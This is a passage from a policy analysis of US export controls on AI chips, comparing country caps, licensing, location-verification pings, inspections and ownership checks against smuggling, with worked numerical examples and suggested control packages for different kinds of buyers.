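| Country cap | Little for BIS, but possibly billions in refused sales | Licensed chips in about 150 countries; small orders exempt | High within one country's licensed trade; low if smugglers use small orders or other countries | Limits the total | Limits the total | Limits the total |
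| License requirement, with or without conditions | Staff time, and delay with every order | Embargoed and other listed countries, plus five since November; many American buyers exempt | Low to medium, since it relies on the buyer's papers | Can stop the first sale | Weak at first, better with repeat orders | Medium if BIS investigates owners |
| Validated end user | Weeks of vetting per company; costly duties for buyers | Potentially most exports, but few small lots | High at approval, lower afterwards | Little help, as front companies would not apply | Weak without outside checks | Strong at approval |
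| End-use checks | About $3,000 per private audit; more if staff fly in | Few sites | High if inspectors open servers, low if they read labels | Strong before the sale, late afterwards | Strong if visits are random and repeated | Weak |
| Trade-data analytics | Analysts and data subscriptions | Many routes, but not falsely described goods | Low against relabeling; higher for openly imported chips | Traces the ring afterwards | Good for large shortfalls | Sometimes finds the parent |

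No tool does well in all three cases. Pings and random visits are strongest in case B, and vetting is strongest in case C. In case A, the best chance to stop diversion is before the sale, through a license review or a pre-license check. After the sale, any tool can at most prevent the next shipment.

The division into rows is somewhat artificial, since BIS can make one tool a condition of another. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS's diffusion rule made national validated end-user authorization conditional on the buyer's ability to verify that its chips had not left the approved country. The rule named delay-based location verification, which includes pings, as one possible method. A buyer that met this condition would have scored better in case B than the table suggests.

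Evasion resistance also depends on who the smuggler is. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Extracting keys is probably beyond a trader who ships servers labeled as tea, but a government laboratory might do it and supply the keys to many smugglers.

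A smuggler might also exploit the imprecision of pings. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, and R Street Institute suggests that smugglers could place chips where the estimate is ambiguous. This would work best if the approved address were close to China, for example in northern Vietnam. The imprecision matters much less for a chip registered in Johor. A 20-mile error could hide a move to Singapore, which might violate a license, but not a move to Shenzhen.

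### Evasions that defeat several tools at once

The tools are less independent than the table's separate rows suggest. A smuggler who splits a large order among shell companies can stay below several limits at once, such as those in the small-order exception and in the notification duty that Grunewald and Fist propose. The smuggler would also get fewer visits from private auditors. All these limits fail if BIS cannot tell which companies have the same owner.

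Ownership data is therefore more useful than its row in the table suggests. An analyst who uses it to link such companies also shows BIS which license applications to read together and which addresses to visit.

A buyer with a hidden owner can pass pings, inspections and the comparison of imports with data center capacity. None of these checks shows who owns the buyer, so passing all three is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

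A wrong list of sales can cause even wider damage, because pings, inspections and a buyer's own reports all depend on a record of which chips the buyer should have. According to IAPS, BIS's license and export records show only cumulative shipments, and its general recordkeeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs.

Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. A ping system using that count would not have raised an alarm when any of the 50,000 uncounted chips failed to reply, and an inspector choosing serial numbers from the same list would never have asked to see them. Customs records exposed the error because they came from a different source. A tool that finds few chips can still be useful if it checks the list the other tools rely on.

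The same problem arises when the seller has a dishonest employee. A senior employee could influence how a customer is screened, the list of chips sold to it and the choice of auditor. If the seller also ran the pings, that employee might suppress an alarm. BIS could reduce this risk by receiving the raw replies directly, or by having someone outside the company hold a copy.

### Why detection per dollar misjudges a cap

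Detection per dollar is a reasonable way to compare two tools that detect the same kind of diversion, as CSET does with pings and inspections. It is misleading when a tool prevents diversion without detecting any.

Deterrence distorts the cost per chip found even for pings. If the system in the example scared off most smugglers, so that they diverted 20,000 chips a year instead of 100,000, it would find only about 11,300 chips instead of 56,700. The cost per chip found would rise from $18 to $88. The system would look about five times worse by this measure, although 80,000 fewer chips a year were going to China.

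A cap never finds any chips, so it would come last in every ranking by detection per dollar, however much diversion it prevented. A fairer measure is how many honest sales it prevents for each diverted chip that it stops. In the example of the country that wants 300,000 H100s, smugglers would divert 60,000 without a cap. The result then depends on how they respond:

| With a cap of 50,000 | Fewer diverted chips | Fewer honest sales | Honest sales lost per diverted chip stopped |
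|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers still get 20 percent | 50,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Smugglers apply first and get 40,000 | 20,000 | 230,000 | 11.5 |

At $25,000 per chip, chipmakers would lose $100,000 to almost $290,000 in legitimate sales for each diverted chip a cap stopped. Even if they could make most of those sales elsewhere, a cap would be an expensive way to prevent ordinary smuggling.

In return, country caps give BIS a limit on diversion that does not depend on detection. Suppose the million chips a year in the other example go to five countries. Without caps, smugglers who learned to fake pings, fooled the inspectors and falsified their papers could divert most of the three million chips shipped in three years. Caps of 50,000 H100s per country would limit the loss to 250,000, plus whatever front companies collected through small orders.

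## Replacing or combining: what tracking could change about the other tools

A country cap limits how many chips can be lost even when nobody detects the diversion, but it also places a heavy burden on honest buyers. Some supporters of location verification think it could ease that burden, because BIS could relax its restrictions on whole countries if it could see which chips had stayed in place. How much BIS could relax them depends on what tracking misses and whether other tools make up for it.

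### The case for relaxing country-wide limits

The argument has four premises:

1. Governments restrict whole countries because they cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers.
2. Tracking supplies much of the missing information.
3. This information is reliable enough to base export decisions on.
4. Governments would act on it and relax the restrictions.

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign paper from CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy group, makes the most ambitious claim about what tracking could change. It says BIS faces an "impossible choice" between broad restrictions, which drive buyers to Chinese chips, and more exports, which smugglers exploit. It argues that with location verification, American companies could export more while BIS concentrated on the smugglers.

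Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes a more cautious proposal in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. When Burga wrote it, the regulations still included the diffusion rule's small-order exception, which limited each company to about 1,700 H100s a year. Burga wanted to lower the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. Buyers there could still get 1,700 chips a year if BIS had certified the chip model as "High Security".

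To get the certification, a chipmaker would have to show either that it and BIS could regularly check, for instance monthly, that the chips had not gone to a prohibited country, or that the chips would become much less useful there. Either way, the protection would have to be costly to defeat. The chipmaker would have to supply the proof, for example by paying outside experts to attack the chip, because BIS lacks the staff for such tests. One approval would cover all identical chips, and BIS could withdraw it if smugglers found a way around the protection.

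Burga calls this approach conditional export controls, meaning that the restrictions on a technology depend on how well its makers have protected it against misuse. BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. This suggests that conditional controls can encourage companies to add protections, but it doesn't prove it, because the companies had other reasons to offer encryption.

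Under the lower limit, a smuggler using small orders would have needed 85 front companies (51,000 ÷ 600) instead of 10 to collect 51,000 uncertified H100s in three years. The smuggler could still have bought certified chips at the old rate, but those would have stopped replying once they left for China.

Burga's proposal tightens the limit for ordinary chips and leaves the limit for certified chips unchanged, so smugglers would gain nothing even if the certification proved worthless. It also would not let any buyer get more chips than before, so it does not go as far as the four premises suggest. Burga notes that other versions could loosen the controls overall.

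The proposal now needs a new legal basis. The November 2026 rule removed several of the diffusion rule's license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS could apply the same idea to the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries by exempting buyers whose chips respond to pings. But this would lose the safety feature, because if the pings turned out to be easy to fake, BIS would have given up license review without gaining reliable tracking.

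### Location is only part of what BIS needs to know

The first premise fits the November 2026 rule well, because BIS chose the five countries for their risk of diversion. The rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, which is a rough way to separate honest buyers from the rest. Tracking could do this better. A Japanese cloud company in Johor whose 5,000 chips all reply every month has given BIS more evidence that it keeps its chips than an American company that has only reported its purchases.

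The premise fits the diffusion rule less well. BIS also wanted to influence where companies built the largest chip clusters, and the same rule introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS described its broader aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion" of AI. Tracking can only replace the part of a limit that exists because of smuggling. Even if a perfect tracking system had confirmed that 200,000 chips were in India, BIS might still have thought that was too many, or worried that someone would steal the models running on them.

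The second premise is true of location but not of ownership or use. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same objection and adds that drawing security conclusions from location would take intensive checks and reliable international cooperation.

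How chips are used matters more now than it did before November. Data centers need a license to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, but BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software online stores use to choose which products to show a customer. If one rack in a building recommended shoes for a Chinese company and another trained a language model for the same company, only the second would count toward the license requirement, even though the pings from both racks would look the same.

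Burga's proposal includes mechanisms that monitor how a chip is used, such as metering its activity, but some of the mechanisms it lists would take years of research. Those that monitor use would also be harder to sell abroad. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, objects that a version of the Act from early 2026 raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting to the US government what customers run on their chips. A simple ping avoids this objection because it reveals so little, but for the same reason it cannot replace vetting buyers.

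If BIS relaxed its limits because of pings alone, smugglers would have a reason to switch to hidden ownership, which pings never detect. In the invented example of 100,000 diverted chips, pings detected 63 percent of the 90,000 chips in cases A and B, or 56,700. If half of those 90,000 chips went to hidden owners instead, pings would detect 28,350.

CSIS reports that critics worry owners could fake a location with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays, but these methods do little against signed pings. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), explains that an attacker can add delay but cannot remove it. Burga thinks only state-backed groups may be able to extract the keys of thousands of chips.

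CSIS's argument about chips that do not reply is stronger. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove diversion. This is a bigger problem if BIS uses tracking to punish buyers than if it uses tracking to reward them. If 9,000 of a company's 10,000 chips reply, BIS can treat those 9,000 as verified and ask about the rest without accusing the company of diversion.

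BIS would still need to know how often a determined owner can fool the system, which nobody has measured. It could find out at modest cost by running pings alongside ordinary licenses for a year, paying experts to attack the system and sending inspectors to check a sample of the chips that replied. Until then, the third premise is plausible but untested.

### Would buyers and governments go along?

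Looser limits would help American chipmakers only if foreign buyers accepted tracked chips. Flynn expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as tracking-free. CSIS compares tracking with the F-35 fighter jet and the Clipper chip. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35, partly because they feared American control through its software. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and whose keys it would have held. Foreign companies won customers by offering alternatives.

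The comparisons with the Clipper chip and the F-35 exaggerate the problem with pings. The Clipper chip would have let the government read private communications, whereas a ping reveals roughly where a chip is. The countries that reconsidered the F-35 also had other reasons, including its rising cost. Flynn calls current foreign worries about American technology unfounded and accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify location, but objects to a government mandate because it might look like American control even if the technology is harmless.

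Buyers will also compare tracking with their alternatives. A data center in Malaysia now needs a license for every order and might well prefer a monthly location ping to a wait of several months. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described Huawei as still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. If that gap closes, American sellers will have less room to impose conditions.

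CSIS recommends making verification voluntary and giving companies that take part easier access to American technology. This would avoid some of the distrust and show how buyers respond to tracking. If most honest buyers chose tracking over ordinary licensing, the fear of lost sales would look exaggerated. Smugglers would presumably stay out, so BIS would have to keep the ordinary license review for everyone who declined.

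The fourth premise is the weakest. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, included a statement that tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partner countries. The June 2026 text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), requires a report with "any recommendations" for more flexible rules on where companies may send chips with security mechanisms, but those recommendations would be nonbinding, and the text contains no promise to relax any rules.

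Some of the Act's supporters do not want looser limits. Dorsey calls location verification an additional layer and writes that it does not reduce the need for strong export controls. Supporters who want tracking so that companies can sell more and supporters who want it on top of the existing restrictions can pass a bill together, but they may not agree on what to do afterwards.

Recent changes in the controls also had little to do with tracking. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, no tracking system was in place. In January 2026 it opened the way for H200 sales to China without requiring location checks, although Tang and Tran find that the sales help Chinese companies offset their shortage of computing power. BIS exempted the UAE's approved buyers partly because of Emirati investment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace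 told Transformer that location verification makes sense as a policy tool only if the US government still cares about restricting China's access to chips. Governments may loosen controls for commercial or diplomatic reasons before tracking is ready, or keep them after it works.

Conditional export controls have an advantage over a plain tracking requirement because BIS would tell buyers in advance what they would get in return for complying. Under a plain requirement, a Malaysian buyer could answer every ping for two years and still have to wait for each license.

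Tracking could also help BIS decide which countries to restrict. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location data would help BIS develop more targeted rules, and Burga wants BIS to revise the list of risky countries as the data show where diversion happens. If nearly all tracked chips in Thailand kept replying for two years, BIS would have a good reason to take Thailand off its list, but it would first have to check that smugglers there were not buying untracked chips instead.

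On balance, the argument supports looser limits on how many tracked chips a vetted buyer may receive. It does not support dropping the vetting.

### How much two tools find together

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends governing AI in layers. A second layer adds less if it fails in the same situations as the first.

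Suppose one tool finds 60 percent of diverted chips and another finds 30 percent. If their failures are independent, the second tool finds 30 percent of the 40 percent that the first one misses:

60 + (0.30 × 40) = 72 percent

They may do much worse or better:

| How the two tools overlap | Diverted chips found |
|---|---|
| Whatever escapes the first also escapes the second | 60% |
| Their failures are independent | 72% |
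| They never find the same chips | 90% |

The invented example of 100,000 diverted chips can show what each tool would add to pings. There, pings miss 37 percent of the chips in case A and license review misses 68 percent. If these failures are independent, both tools miss 0.37 × 0.68, or about 25 percent. The same calculation for the other cases and tools gives:

| Tools used | Chips found | Added to pings |
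|---|---|---|
| Pings alone | 56,700 | – |
| Pings and on-site visits | 61,800 | 5,100 |
| Pings and trade and ownership records | 62,100 | 5,400 |
| Pings and license review | 66,400 | 9,700 |
| All four | 74,600 | 17,900 |

Of the other three tools, license review adds the most to tracking pings, partly because it can find hidden owners. Even together, all four tools find only 39 percent of the chips in case C.

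These figures are probably too high for real smugglers. A smuggler who buys older chips without tracking software, splits the orders and keeps each company small would escape pings and get few visits. Both tools would then tend to miss the same smugglers, so adding a second tool would help less than the table shows.

### Pairs that cover each other's gaps

In the table, on-site visits add little because the inspectors do not use the ping results. In its 2026 study of verification methods, IAPS suggests a better arrangement, in which pings are the first line of detection and anomalies prompt a video or on-site inspection.

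Suppose there are 200 data centers, 20 of which have secretly sent chips to China, and BIS can make 20 visits. If it chooses sites at random, it will reach about two of the 20 smugglers. Now suppose missing replies raise alarms at 18 of the smugglers and at 22 honest sites with broken or disconnected chips. Twenty random visits among these 40 sites would reach about nine smugglers. If video calls first cleared half of the honest sites, the same 20 visits would reach about 12, provided no smuggler staged a convincing call.

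BIS should still send a few inspectors to sites where every chip replies. Otherwise an owner who had learned to fake replies would never get a visit. If BIS kept four of the 20 visits for this purpose and skipped the video calls, it would find about seven smugglers instead of nine, which seems an acceptable loss for testing the pings.

Inspections can also replace pings in data centers that are deliberately offline. There are probably few enough of these to visit regularly. Buyers should have to tell BIS before delivery that a site will be offline and agree to visits at short notice, to discourage them from using the exemption to avoid tracking.

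Import records can narrow down where chips went missing before they came online. If customs recorded the servers' arrival in Malaysia but the chips never replied, BIS should ask the importer and search warehouses there. If customs recorded no arrival, BIS should start with the freight company. BIS would need prompt access to the records and a way to match a shipment to serial numbers, which customs forms often lack.

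Investigators can add hidden trackers to shipments that look suspicious before they leave. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers whose shipments the authorities have tracked.

Case C needs ownership checks, whatever other tools BIS uses. A check before the sale cannot reveal a later change of owner, so BIS could require a new check at fixed intervals and with every large order.

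A license condition can attach consequences to what tracking finds. IAPS stresses that its verification mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. If the license requires chips to reply regularly to pings, BIS can hold the next order when they stop replying, without first proving that anyone smuggled them. For a validated end user, monthly pings would also provide information during the long gaps between reports.

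Tracking can also make quantity limits less crude. Instead of capping a country's total, BIS could limit how many unverified chips each buyer holds. In the earlier example, a front company with monthly deliveries and a 60-day deadline for the first reply received three shipments before the first one missed its deadline. If each contained 500 chips, the company would have 1,500. A limit of 500 unverified chips would stop deliveries after the first shipment but hardly affect an honest buyer that installed its chips quickly.

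A limit of this kind fails if smugglers learn to fake replies, because BIS would then count the missing chips as verified. A country cap would still work. BIS could set the cap well above expected legitimate demand and review any country that reached it before allowing more chips to go there. This would not stop ordinary smuggling, but it would limit how many chips could be diverted through a country if the pings failed without BIS noticing.

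### Pairs that mostly duplicate each other

Pings and a company's inventory software both depend on chips being switched on and connected, so neither can track chips in sealed servers. The software can help an honest owner explain why a chip isn't responding to pings, but BIS gains little by requiring it as a separate check.

A seller's customer questionnaire and a search of the company register can also fail together. If the register lists a nominee as the owner, the nominee will give the same name on the questionnaire. Both answers come from the same person, so the match may be falsely reassuring. Bank records or an interview about where the money came from would provide more evidence.

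Country caps and license requirements also overlap, because the diffusion rule's caps counted only licensed chips. A smuggler who evaded the license requirement would also have evaded the cap. The cap would have added protection only against bad decisions by BIS reviewers.

### Packages for three kinds of buyer

The right combination depends on what a buyer does with its chips. The packages below are illustrations, and BIS would have to adjust their numerical limits with experience. All three assume chips that support signed pings. A buyer of older chips would need more inspections instead.

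| | Large cloud company | Regional data center | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100,000 chips in several countries | 4,000 chips in Malaysia | Sells 3,000 chips a year in Malaysia |
| Before the sale | Advance approval after full vetting | License for each order, with a check of the owners and their money | License naming the final buyer of each lot |
| Tracking | Monthly pings | Monthly pings, the first within 30 days | First ping from the final buyer's site within 60 days |
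| Visits | Random sites, and every offline site | One in the first three months, then about two a year at random | Warehouse checks at short notice, with servers opened |
| Quantity limit | None by country | 1,000 chips that have not yet replied for two months | 500 chips that have not yet replied from the final buyer's site |

The case for looser limits is strongest for large cloud companies. An American company already needs no license in the five countries, so this package would attach new requirements to its exemption. A Japanese or German competitor would no longer have to wait for each license. At Grunewald's estimate of $2.50 per chip, private audits of 100,000 chips worth $2.5 billion would cost about $250,000 a year.

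BIS should require such a company to account for each chip that does not report for several months, rather than allow it a fixed percentage of such chips. Two percent of 100,000 chips is 2,000 chips, worth $50 million. The company would also need to screen its remote customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies after the original export, and operators should consider separating the computing power for those customers from the rest. An auditor could then more easily check that the computing power for those customers stays below the license threshold.

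The regional data center gets its chips in stages because BIS knows less about it. The two-month wait between lots matters because smugglers can keep chips in place for a short time, as they reportedly did with the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia. If BIS had released the second lot as soon as chips in the first responded, the buyer could have collected all 2,400. With a two-month wait, the buyer would have had only 1,000 when the chips stopped responding.

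This protection would delay shipments to honest buyers. A company that ordered 4,000 chips in four lots would get the last 1,000 at least six months after the first, and might lose customers while it waited. BIS could shorten the wait for a company with a good record or with owners who are easy to verify. Two visits a year, at $3,000 each, would cost only $6,000, compared with $100 million for the chips.

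Resellers are the hardest to supervise because their chips are normally in boxes. The November rule helps by requiring a license for transfers within Malaysia as well as exports to it, so BIS can ask who the final buyer is each time. A reseller would get new stock only as its customers' chips came online. If every lot of 500 took the full 60 days, an honest reseller could still sell about 3,000 chips a year.

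A dishonest reseller could take its first 500 chips and disappear. If chips that cost $25,000 sell in China for one and a half times as much, it would gain about $6 million. BIS could cut that gain to about $600,000 by limiting new resellers to 50 chips, then raise the limit as their customers' chips responded to location checks. Some smugglers would still try repeatedly, since a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars. BIS would need ownership and shipping records to notice that the next reseller had the same director or used the same freight company.
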